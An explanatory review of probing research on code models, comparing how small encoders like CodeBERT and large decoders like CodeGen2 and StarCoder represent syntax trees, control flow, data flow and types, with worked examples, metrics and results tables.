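# Knowledge of program syntax and semantics in large decoder code models compared with small encoders

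## Code models, program structure and how knowledge of it is tested

A code model is a neural network trained on source code, usually with its comments and documentation. Programmers use code models to complete a half-written line, find a function that matches a description, translate between languages or write whole programs. The model receives code as a flat sequence of text fragments, which only implies the program's structure. Expressions nest inside statements, one statement can determine whether another runs, and a value set on one line may be used forty lines later. Since the early 2020s researchers have studied how much of this structure the models represent. They found that small models such as CodeBERT represent more of the grammar of code than of its meaning. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of the much larger models that followed, and much of the disagreement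 comes from differences in which models they test, what they count as meaning and how they measure it.

### Encoders, decoders and their training

Nearly all current code models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the code into tokens, such as keywords, brackets, names or pieces of long names, and the model gives each token a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the hidden width.

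Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention: each token's new vector draws on a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *UniXcoder*, write the step as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the previous layer's hidden states, and d is the dimension of the vectors in Q and K. M is a mask with one entry for every pair of tokens. An entry of 0 lets the first token attend to the second, and an entry of minus infinity sets that attention weight to zero.

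The architectures differ in their attention masks. In an encoder, every mask entry is 0, so each token can attend to everything before and after it. In a decoder, the entries above the diagonal are minus infinity, so each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A decoder's hidden state for an early token therefore contains no information about the particular code that follows, which can lower decoders' scores in some tests. In an encoder-decoder, input tokens attend to one another freely, while output tokens attend to the whole input and to the output so far. UniXcoder is a single network that can run in any of these modes, depending on which mask the user selects.

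Training differs accordingly. Encoders mostly learn by masked language modelling. In Guo and colleagues' version, the training program picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask marker, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves the rest alone, and the model has to recover the originals from the context on both sides. Decoders learn to predict the next token, with the loss

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

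which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually follows. Encoder-decoders often learn by span denoising: the encoder receives code with short stretches missing, and the decoder writes the missing stretches.

Many models add to these recipes. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is also trained to spot tokens that another model has swapped in. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) starts from CodeBERT's parameters and takes a graph of how values pass between variables as additional input. It is trained to predict hidden edges in that graph, so a high score on a data-flow test is partly a score on its own training task. CodeT5 is trained to recover the names of variables and functions, according to *CodeT5-RNN* (2026). CodeT5's successor, *CodeT5+* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2023), combines span denoising with next-token prediction and tasks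 that match code to descriptions.

Among the decoders, *CodeGen* (2022) uses plain next-token prediction. The models in *Code Llama* (2023) start from Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and are trained on another 500 billion tokens, or a trillion for the largest. Most of them also learn infilling, which means filling a gap using the code on both sides. The training program cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and puts the middle last. The decoder still attends only to earlier tokens, but these now include the code that follows the gap. SantaCoder and StarCoder, from the open research collaboration BigCode, also learned infilling.

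| Model | Kind | Parameters | Layers | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | encoder | 125M | 12 | 768 |
| GraphCodeBERT | encoder | 125M | 12 | 768 |
| UniXcoder | switchable | about 125M | 12 | 768 |
| CodeT5-base | encoder-decoder | 220M | 12 + 12 | 768 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | encoder-decoder | 770M | 24 + 24 | 1,024 |
| CodeGen | decoder | 350M / 2.7B / 6.1B / 16.1B | 20 / 32 / 33 / 34 | 1,024 / 2,560 / 4,096 / 6,144 |
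| SantaCoder | decoder | 1.1B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Code Llama 7B | decoder | 7B | 32 | 4,096 |
| StarCoder | decoder | 15.5B | 40 | 6,144 |

CodeT5+ also comes in sizes up to 16B, and Code Llama in sizes up to 70B. Some published parameter counts are inconsistent. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, list CodeBERT at 220M, but Feng and colleagues give 125M. They also test a 3.7B model that they call CodeGen. CodeGen has no 3.7B version, but its successor *CodeGen2* (2023) does, and CodeGen2 models are trained partly to predict the next token and partly to recover hidden spans.

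### The structure of a small program

The following Python function returns the largest number in a list by keeping a running maximum.

```python
def running_max(xs):      # line 1
    best = xs[0]          # line 2
    for x in xs:          # line 3
        if x > best:      # line 4
            best = x      # line 5
    return best           # line 6
```

A parser turns this text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which records how the parts nest. The function definition is at the top, and its body has three children: the assignment on line 2, the loop and the return statement. The loop contains the `if`, and the `if` contains a comparison and the assignment on line 5. The leaves are the tokens.

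Researchers test models with different questions about such trees. Anand and colleagues ask whether two tokens are siblings and how many steps apart they are. The word `if` on line 4 is three steps from the `x` beside it: up to the `if` statement, down to the comparison, and down to `x`. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, ask for the path from the root to a token and for the depth of the whole tree. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, distrust step counts because two tokens can be few steps apart but have little syntactic relation. They ask instead whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, and which role a token plays. For example, the `x` on line 3 is a loop variable, while the identical `x` on line 4 is one side of a comparison.

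The control flow graph (CFG) has an edge from each statement to any statement that can run directly after it. Line 2 leads to line 3. Line 3 leads to line 4 if the list has another element and to line 6 if it has run out. Line 4 leads to line 5 when the comparison is true and back to line 3 when it is false, and line 5 always leads back to line 3.

Control dependence is a narrower relation that links a statement to the condition that decides whether the statement runs. Line 5 depends on line 4, and line 4 depends on line 3 because line 4 never runs if the loop is empty. Line 6 does not depend on line 3, even though a control-flow edge joins them, because the return statement runs once the loop finishes, whatever happened inside it.

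Data dependence links a statement that uses a value to the statement that set it. Line 4 uses `x` from line 3. Lines 4 and 6 both use `best`, which comes from line 2 at first and from line 5 after any update, so each line has two possible sources for that variable. Matching names is not enough to find these dependences. Line 5 contains the name `best` but overwrites the old value without using it, so it has no data dependence on line 2. It depends on line 3, which sets `x`.

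Guo, Ren and colleagues draw the graph between individual variables instead of whole statements, with an edge wherever one variable's value comes from another. Later tests often distinguish two kinds of edge. For example, `best` on line 5 is "computed from" `x`, while `best` on line 6 "comes from" an earlier `best`.

Finally, types describe what kind of value each expression has. If `xs` is a list of integers, then `x` and `best` are integers, `x > best` is a Boolean (true or false), and the function returns an integer. The Python code declares none of these types, while a Java version would have to declare most of them. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) uses this contrast to look for types in the hidden states of SantaCoder and Code Llama.

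### Where syntax ends and semantics begins

This literature mostly treats the AST as syntax and everything else above as semantics. Guo, Ren and colleagues call the AST "syntactic-level" structure and data flow "semantic-level" structure. Ma and colleagues class the AST as syntax, and control flow, control dependence and data dependence as semantics.

The line between syntax and semantics is a convention and could be drawn elsewhere. A program analyser works out all of these graphs from the text. Guo, Ren and colleagues obtain data flow by parsing the code into an AST and then adding edges between the variables at its leaves. Most of the control-flow edges in `running_max` follow from the keywords and the indentation. Semantics here means static semantics, the facts about a program's meaning that one can establish without running it.

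That leaves out what the program computes. Changing `>` to `<` on line 4 makes the function return the minimum, but the tree keeps its shape and every edge and type stays the same. Replacing the original lines 4 and 5 with `best = max(best, x)` changes the tree and the graphs but not the number the function returns. A model could therefore represent every dependence in a program correctly and still carry no information about its result.

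Some tests concern program behaviour. Troshin and Chirkova tested whether a probe could distinguish 550 accepted solutions to one programming-contest problem from 384 rejected ones. But they also count readability, as rated by developers, as a semantic task, though it is very different from data dependence. When two papers disagree about "semantics", the first question is whether they tested the same thing.

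### Probes and prompts

One of two common ways to test a model for such knowledge is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the code from the model's hidden states. The researcher runs programs through the model, stores the hidden states, labels them with the correct answers from a parser or program analyser, and trains the probe on part of the data. The model's parameters stay fixed. The probe's score on the remaining data indicates how much information about the property the hidden states make available.

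A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible label, and b is a vector of constants. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a relation such as data dependence, the researcher usually joins the hidden states of the two tokens end to end and uses the longer vector as h.

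A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts at least one extra layer in between:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

An MLP probe applies a function g that sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of entries in the hidden state. This difference from a linear probe matters most for relations between tokens. Given two joined hidden states, a linear probe can only add a score for the first token to a score for the second, so it cannot check whether the two match, for instance whether both are the variable `best`. An MLP can learn such a check, but it can also learn a good deal by itself, with little help from the model.

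Probing set-ups vary between papers. Ma and colleagues compare whole stretches of code, so they compress each stretch into one vector with a small trainable attention layer and then apply an MLP. Most studies train a separate probe for every layer and report the best one. To avoid inflating their result, Troshin and Chirkova choose the layer on one quarter of their data and report the average over the other three quarters. Differences in model width complicate comparisons. Two joined hidden states have 1,536 entries in CodeBERT and 8,192 in Code Llama 7B, so a probe on the larger model has over five times as many weights per label to fit.

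The other kind of test is a prompt. The researcher gives the model code and asks it to write out the syntax tree, list the control-flow edges or answer a question such as which lines could have set the value that line 6 returns. Prompting doesn't require access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models whose weights are private. But the answers are not direct evidence of what the hidden states represent. The model may answer wrongly because it lacks the information, misinterpreted the instruction or got the output format wrong. It may also reach a right answer by working through the code step by step in text, without a ready-made representation of the structure in its hidden states.

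Prompts also cannot be used to test encoders. Guo, Lu and colleagues point out that an encoder needs an additional decoder, trained from scratch, before it can generate anything. Direct comparisons between CodeBERT and the large decoders therefore rely almost entirely on probes.

### Scoring a probe

Most pairs of statements in a program have no dependence between them, which makes accuracy a poor score. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, 10 with a dependence edge and 90 without. A probe that finds 5 of the 10 edges and reports 5 that do not exist has an accuracy of 90%, the same as a probe that predicts "no edge" for every pair.

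The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported edges that are real, with recall, the share of real edges that the probe reports:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Both are 0.5 in the example, so F1 is 0.5. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If the pairs without an edge are the positive class, the same answers have an F1 of 0.94. For tasks with many labels, researchers often use macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

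Ma and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which has the same value whichever class is treated as positive. It uses all four counts: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

$$MCC = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

With the numbers above, the numerator is 5 × 85 − 5 × 5 = 400 and the denominator is the square root of 10 × 10 × 90 × 90, or 900. The MCC is therefore 0.44, whichever class counts as positive. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. For a probe that always answers "no edge", the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Some papers report MCC as a percentage.

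### Why a high score proves little by itself

A hidden state nearly always still identifies its token, so a probe can do well by memorizing each token's most common label. If most variables named `count` in the training data are integers, a probe can label `count` an integer every time, even if the model does not represent types.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using English text. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to each occurrence of that word, regardless of context. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

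$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They ran this test on hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and the MLP 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Because the MLP could learn almost any labelling of words, its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the MLP's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

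Comparing layers or models on accuracy alone is risky because another measure can reverse the result. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because their labels are random. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solver just memorises the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity ranked one method as the worst at isolating what the model knows, while the paper's other experiments ranked it best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. These are reasons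 to treat selectivity as a rough guide, but not to go back to accuracy alone, since the critics accept that probes need some sort of baseline.

Selectivity depends on the design of the control task, so Gorgone and Carcassi's figures for code are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's. Gorgone and Carcassi give a random label to each single token instead of each word, and they also randomise the variable names in their programs. This leaves the probe nothing to memorise, and the control score falls to chance, which is 12.5% with eight types. A probe with 97.5% accuracy then has a selectivity of 85, whereas Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had 26 at nearly the same accuracy.

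Troshin and Chirkova use simpler controls, fitted to each task. For example, their probe for syntax tree depth must outperform a regression based only on the number of tokens in the code. For comparing models, a property is decodable when a probe predicts it from hidden states better than this kind of control does. The model may still not use that property. Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that their own probes cannot show that type information has any causal role in the code a model writes.

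## What studies of small encoders found

Researchers began to probe code models in 2021, when most of the models available to them were encoders or encoder-decoders with fewer than 250 million parameters. Their work up to 2023 is usually summarized as showing that these models captured syntax well and semantics poorly. The evidence that they captured syntax is strong. Their results on semantics vary greatly by task, and in one study the models scored highest on the task labelled "semantic".

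### The first probes

In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear probes on Java code. They compared CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERTa (a smaller, six-layer encoder) against BERT, an encoder trained only on English text. Each task had 10,000 examples, with every label equally common.

| Task | Their label | Chance | BERT | Best code model |
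|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the method, in five ranges | surface | 20% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Type of AST node, out of 20 | syntactic | 5% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Cyclomatic complexity, 0 to 9 | structural | 10% | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Misspelled type name | semantic | 50% | 86.9% | 97.2% |

Scores are highest on the semantic task here, but the task has little to do with meaning. Karmakar and Robbes made the faulty examples by swapping neighbouring letters in type names, which turns `float` into something like `flaot`. A model that knows how type names are spelled can spot the error without knowing what a type is.

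Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the control flow graph. For `running_max` it is 3, one more than the number of decisions (the loop and the `if`). If control flow counts as semantics, then predicting complexity is a semantic task, and the study does show a gap between syntax and semantics. The probes predicted the node type correctly at least 85% of the time with every model, but they got the complexity right less than half the time. GraphCodeBERT was only four points ahead of a model that had never trained on code. However, predicting complexity is also much harder, because it depends on a whole method rather than a single token.

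### Recovering syntax trees

The strongest results of 2022 concern syntax alone. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) tested CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in three ways, starting with attention. They took pairs of non-adjacent tokens with an attention weight above 0.3 and counted how often the two had the same parent in the AST. Each model has 144 attention heads, 12 per layer, which compute separate sets of weights. In the best of these heads, the share was 67% for CodeBERT and 59% for GraphCodeBERT. Wan and colleagues did not report how often such pairs share a parent by chance. They also tested only the 0.3 threshold, which later drew criticism.

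Their second test, a structural probe, does have a baseline. The probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

comes close to the number of steps between tokens i and j in the AST. Wan and colleagues then measured how well the predicted distances ranked the token pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On Python code the correlation was 0.85 for CodeBERT and 0.86 for GraphCodeBERT, both at layer 5. With CodeBERT's input vectors, before any layer had mixed in context, it was already 0.60.

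The third test required no probe training. It split the code in two where neighbouring tokens differed most in their attention patterns or hidden states, then split each part again until only single tokens remained. Scored against the real ASTs, the resulting trees had an F1 of 51.3% for GraphCodeBERT and 45.4% for CodeBERT. A fixed rule that always splits off the first token scored 26.4%.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, objected that these trees are binary and have no labels, which makes them hard to compare meaningfully with real ASTs. They set out to recover the whole labelled tree. They first rewrite each AST as a list that records the height and label of the lowest common ancestor of every two neighbouring tokens. The probe projects the 768-dimensional hidden states onto a 128-dimensional subspace, where the squared distance between neighbouring tokens predicts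 the ancestor's height and the difference between their vectors predicts its label. To rebuild the tree, an algorithm splits the code at the largest distance and repeats this within each part.

A node counts as correct only if its type, first token and last token all match. For line 5 of `running_max`, the probe would have to produce an assignment that starts at `best` and ends at `x`. The F1 scores at each model's best layer were as follows.

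| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input vectors | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa (English text only) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5's encoder | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The best layers were in the middle: layer 5 for CodeBERT, 4 or 5 for GraphCodeBERT and 6 to 8 for CodeT5. A subspace of 64 to 128 dimensions worked best. Smaller subspaces have too few dimensions to represent the syntax tree, and larger ones include information unrelated to syntax that interferes with recovering it.

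The models score far above the random-layer baseline, which shows that the probe is not simply learning to parse by itself. On Python, CodeBERT scores 0.38 above this baseline, but RoBERTa, which was trained on English, scores 0.31 above it. Most of the syntax that this probe can recover from CodeBERT can therefore also be recovered from RoBERTa, which makes it harder to interpret these scores as knowledge of programming languages.

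Neither of these studies tested semantics, so neither is evidence of a gap. Wan and colleagues left control flow and data flow to future work.

### Data flow and program behaviour

Troshin and Chirkova studied syntax and semantics together and were the first to describe the gap. They concluded that "pretrained models show limited understanding of code semantics". Their linear-probe error rates for CodeT5 and PLBART, an encoder-decoder with 140 million parameters, include the following.

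| Task | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder | PLBART encoder | PLBART decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from the root to a token | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Whether a variable is declared | 1.4% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Whether a variable is misused | 4.6% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Data-flow edge | 16.1% | 23.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Accepted or rejected contest solution | 22.8% | 26.8% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
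| Readability | 24.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 23.7% |

The encoders' errors mostly rise from the top of the table to the bottom, but the rows have different baselines, so the rise doesn't by itself show a steady decline from syntax to semantics. Karmakar and Robbes (2023) point out in *INSPECT* that a probe could get 90% on the declaration task by always answering "declared". On the contest task, always answering "accepted" would be right for 59% of the programs, so CodeT5's 77% is a real improvement on guessing.

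The contest result is weak because BERT did about as well as the code models. BERT trailed them on every task except contest solutions and readability. The gap in this study thus mainly reflects how much training on code adds, which is a good deal for syntax and variables but next to nothing for whether a program works. The data are also limited, especially for readability, which has only 200 rated snippets. The same CodeT5 model has a readability error of 24.7% in one of the study's comparisons and 22.1% in another, a difference of about five snippets.

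When Troshin and Chirkova repeated the tasks with a three-layer MLP, it did significantly better than the linear probe on data-flow edges and about the same on the rest. A linear probe cannot check whether two tokens match, so part of the 16% error probably comes from the probe. Troshin and Chirkova list data flow among the things the models represent. The abstract of their published version gives semantic equivalence, meaning that two programs do the same thing, as its example of what models may miss. They therefore counted data flow as a strength when they first described the gap, whereas Ma and colleagues later counted data dependence as semantics.

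CodeT5's encoder had an error of only 4.6% on variable misuse, which also fits badly with a general weakness in semantics. Using the wrong variable usually leaves the syntax intact, so finding the mistake takes some information about what the variables are for.

To test where the information comes from, Troshin and Chirkova masked all the punctuation in the code, and PLBART's performance fell to about BERT's level or below. Masking keywords such as `for` and `if` made little difference. Brackets and semicolons mark much of the nesting in Java, so the models may get a large part of their syntax from shallow cues.

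### Tasks with balanced labels

In 2023 Karmakar and Robbes tried to fix uneven baselines. They drew 10,000 examples for each of 15 tasks from eight million Java methods, again with all labels equally common. They trained linear probes on BERT and on eight code models with 84 to 223 million parameters. The results on ten of the tasks show the range.

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
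| Kind of keyword, operator or symbol | 10% | 54.0% | 79.2% |
| Kind of identifier | 25% | 67.8% | 79.5% |
| Misspelled type name | 50% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Comparison turned into an assignment | 50% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50% | 51.4% | 71.2% |
| One identifier replaced by another | 50% | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| Keyword replaced by a similar one | 50% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10% | 34.6% | 39.5% |
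| Number of possible execution paths | 10% | 29.0% | 35.4% |
| Number of different operators | 10% | 20.4% | 24.0% |

The keyword task guards against memorising by testing the probe on keywords it did not train on. A probe trained on `int` and `double`, for example, is tested on `float` and `short`, so it has to rely on something the whole category shares.

Karmakar and Robbes concluded that the models represent semantic properties better than structural ones. This appears to reverse the usual gap largely because they label the tasks differently. Their semantic tasks involve detecting whether code has been tampered with, and their structural tasks involve counting operators, variables, branches and paths. The models do especially poorly on the control-flow tasks, which are classed as structural here but would usually be called semantic. The two groups are also not matched, since most of the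 structural tasks have ten possible answers and all the tampering tasks have two.

Two of the tasks are closely matched, since both involve a small edit somewhere in a method and a yes-or-no answer. One swaps neighbouring tokens (`int foo = 4` becomes `int = foo 4`), which usually breaks the syntax. The other replaces an identifier with another from the same method, which usually changes the meaning but not the syntax. The best scores were 71.2% and 71.0%, and BERT was near chance on both. The gap between syntax and semantics therefore almost disappears in the only comparison in these studies that holds difficulty roughly constant. One pair of tasks is limited evidence, though, and a random replacement can be easy to spot if the new name is of the wrong kind, such as a method name where a variable should be.

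The low scores on counting may also come from the set-up. For most tasks, Karmakar and Robbes gave the probe a single summary vector for the whole method, which in BERT-style models is the hidden state of a marker at the start. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, found that this is a poor choice for code. A BERT model they trained on Java attended mostly to identifiers and separators, and much less to the marker. When they used the hidden states of identifiers instead of the marker's to find duplicate code with CodeBERT, the F1 score rose by 21–24%. The hidden states of individual tokens could well contain information about branches that is mostly lost in the summary vector.

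### Small decoders and the effect of size

Neither Wan and colleagues nor Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado tested decoder-only models. Troshin and Chirkova included one, CodeGPT2, with 117 million parameters, and it did poorly on variable misuse. The attention mask may explain some of this, because it hides later code, which often contains the evidence that a variable is wrong. They also probed the decoder halves of CodeT5 and PLBART. On variable misuse, CodeT5's decoder had nearly four times the error of its encoder, while PLBART's two halves were much closer. These decoders are imperfect substitutes for a model like StarCoder, because they are trained alongside an encoder and can use its output.

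Karmakar and Robbes tried two decoders, CodeGen and CodeGPT, but dropped both because they were "severely under-performing". They suspected that decoders are harder to probe, and that models trained on a continuous stream of files may not clearly recognize where a single function begins and ends. The poor results could therefore reflect the test as much as the models. They published no scores for either decoder, so their table of 15 tasks has none to compare with later work.

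Early studies offer little evidence on the effect of model size. Troshin and Chirkova compared a smaller and a larger version of both CodeT5 and PLBART. In both families, the larger model was better at spotting undeclared and misused variables. Its error on misused variables was 4.6% rather than 6.4% for CodeT5, and 5.3% rather than 8.0% for PLBART. The larger models were very slightly worse on both syntax tasks, tree depth and the path to a token, and data-flow error hardly changed. Among the eight code models that Karmakar and Robbes tested, the 125M CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT did best and the largest model came fourth, but the models also differed in training data and objectives. Karmakar and Robbes concluded that measuring the effect of size would require models that differ only in size.

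## The view that larger models encode less program structure

One view is that large decoders represent program structure worse than small models do. Anand and colleagues tested models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters and concluded that those with billions of parameters encode significantly less information about code than those with a few hundred million. They also concluded that models of every size represent some kinds of relations between tokens but largely miss others.

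Earlier studies mostly tested whether a given structure could be found in a model. A model can pass that test without encoding most of the structure, so Anand's team looked for what was missing. They drew 3,000 Python functions from the test portion of CodeSearchNet, a collection of two million comment-code pairs from GitHub. They removed the comments and kept only functions under 500 tokens, because CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder accept at most 512.

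### Attention as a graph

The first half of the study treats attention as a graph. For each function and attention head, the nodes are the tokens, and an edge joins two tokens if the attention weight between them exceeds a threshold. The researchers compare this graph with two others. The syntax graph joins all tokens that have the same parent in the AST, and the data-flow graph joins two variables if the value of one comes from the other. They score the match by precision and recall, using the attention edges in place of the edges a probe would report.

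The result depends heavily on the threshold for attention weights. Wan and colleagues set it at 0.3, reported only precision, and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above the threshold. The weights from one token add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3. In the five small models for which Anand and colleagues give figures, only 0.08% to 0.22% of all weights exceed 0.3. Another 0.76% to 1.64% lie between 0.05 and 0.3, so the higher threshold discards roughly nine in ten of the weights above 0.05. A head can then have high precision on a few edges while missing nearly all the others.

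A high threshold also favours heads that attend to the next token, because they put a large weight on a single position. Neighbouring tokens often have the same parent, as `for` and `x` do on line 3 of `running_max`, so a head that tracks only position can seem to track syntax. This objection is weaker against Wan and colleagues than the one about recall. They did not count adjacent tokens as syntactically related, and they measured how much each head's attention varied between programs, which helps to identify heads that respond only to position. Their 67% for CodeBERT's best head is still evidence that some strong attention weights follow syntax, but it does not measure how much of the tree those weights cover.

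Anand and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, where most heads had their best F-score, and measured recall as well as precision. They then grouped the edges by the kinds of token each one joins. For example, the five tokens `for`, `x`, `in`, `xs` and `:` on line 3 all have the loop as their parent, so the syntax graph has ten edges among them. Three edges join pairs of the syntactic tokens `for`, `in` and `:`, one joins the identifiers `x` and `xs`, and six join a syntactic token to an identifier.

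Attention recovered relations among syntactic tokens and among identifiers, including data-flow edges, but it did poorly on relations between the two groups. If the models really lack these relations, the loss is serious. On line 3, for example, these relations connect `for` and `in` to the variables, which distinguishes the loop variable from the list it runs over.

The researchers support this finding with graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, here divided by the number of nodes. Attention graphs were closer to the data-flow graph, and to a syntax graph without identifiers, than to the complete syntax graph. But removing identifiers also makes the target easier to match. Suppose a head has no edges on line 3. Matching the complete syntax graph would take 10 added edges for five nodes, a distance of 2 per node. Without the identifiers, it would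 take three edges for three nodes, a distance of 1, even though the head has still captured none of the structure.

A more general reason not to rely on attention weights alone is that a weight sets how much of another token's transformed vector a head adds, but the effect also depends on the size of that vector. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, took both into account for CodeBERT on Java and Python and found that the size of the weighted vectors matched the syntax better than the weights did. An attention graph could therefore have low recall because it omits part of what the head does, which makes the tests on hidden states more important.

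### Clustering hidden states

Anand and colleagues analyzed hidden states with *DirectProbe*, a method that does not train a classifier. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) designed it because the trained classifiers usually used as probes can be unreliable. In one of their tasks on English text, the same type of classifier varied in accuracy by as much as 8 percentage points between training runs. A linear probe may also underrate a model whose information only a more complex probe can extract.

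DirectProbe starts with each training example in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. When no more merges are possible, DirectProbe gives each test example the label of the nearest cluster.

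Zhou and Srikumar found that this accuracy correlated strongly with that of the best classifier they could train. A low score is therefore some evidence that the information is hard to find by any method. However, the tasks on which they describe the two accuracies as close all involved single words. Anand's team applied the method only to pairs of tokens:

- Tree distance: a keyword and another token are 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 steps apart in the AST, with 1,300 pairs for each distance.
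- Siblings: a keyword and another token either have the same parent or do not, with 1,500 pairs of each kind.
- Data flow: two identifiers have a "comes from" edge, a "computed from" edge or no edge, again with 1,500 pairs of each kind.

They ran the first two tasks twice, once with any kind of second token and once with identifiers only. In every task, they used 80% of the pairs to form the clusters and the rest for testing, with the same pairs for every model.

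The study's main tables cover only each model's last layer, which can contain less syntactic information than earlier layers because training adapts it to the model's own task. UniXcoder's average accuracy falls from 75% at layer 5 to 47% at layer 12 on tree distance, and from 84% to 51.5%, close to chance, on siblings with identifiers. This 125M-parameter encoder would appear to capture as little syntax as the weakest large decoder if judged only by its last layer.

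The appendix has results for some middle layers. The table below averages accuracy across labels. Where the appendix gives two middle layers, the table uses the one with the better tree-distance score. The study refers to CodeGen2 3.7B as CodeGen.

| Model and layer | Tree distance, any token | Tree distance, identifiers | Siblings, any token | Siblings, identifiers | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
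| Chance | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| GraphCodeBERT, 5 | 76.0% | 67.2% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| CodeT5, 9 | 73.8% | 63.2% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| CodeT5+ 220M, 5 | 67.6% | 61.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| CodeT5+ 770M, 12 | 68.2% | 63.6% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| CodeT5+ 2B encoder, 10 | 66.2% | 61.2% | 87.0% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| CodeT5+ 2B decoder, 16 | 50.6% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 72.0% |
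| CodeGen2 3.7B, 8 | 64.2% | 59.2% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 74.7% |

These figures support Anand and colleagues on syntax. The two large decoders have the lowest tree-distance scores in both columns, and they trail GraphCodeBERT on every task. The tree-distance gaps remain when a middle layer is chosen, and they are well beyond sampling error, which is about two and a half points either way for 1,300 test pairs.

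### Data flow and mixed pairs

The claim is weaker for data flow. At the last layer, CodeGen2 has an accuracy of 0.63 on pairs without an edge, 0.86 on "comes from" edges and 0.92 on "computed from" edges. CodeT5, a much smaller model, has 0.57, 0.86 and 0.90. CodeGen2 is level or slightly ahead on each, with an average of 80.3% against 77.7%. CodeT5 leads at the middle layers, and when each model is measured at its best tested layer, CodeT5 averages 81.3% and CodeGen2 80.3%. GraphCodeBERT is clearly ahead of both at 87.7%, but recovering data-flow edges was part of its training. CodeBERT had no such training and reaches 86.3%, so small encoders still have an advantage.

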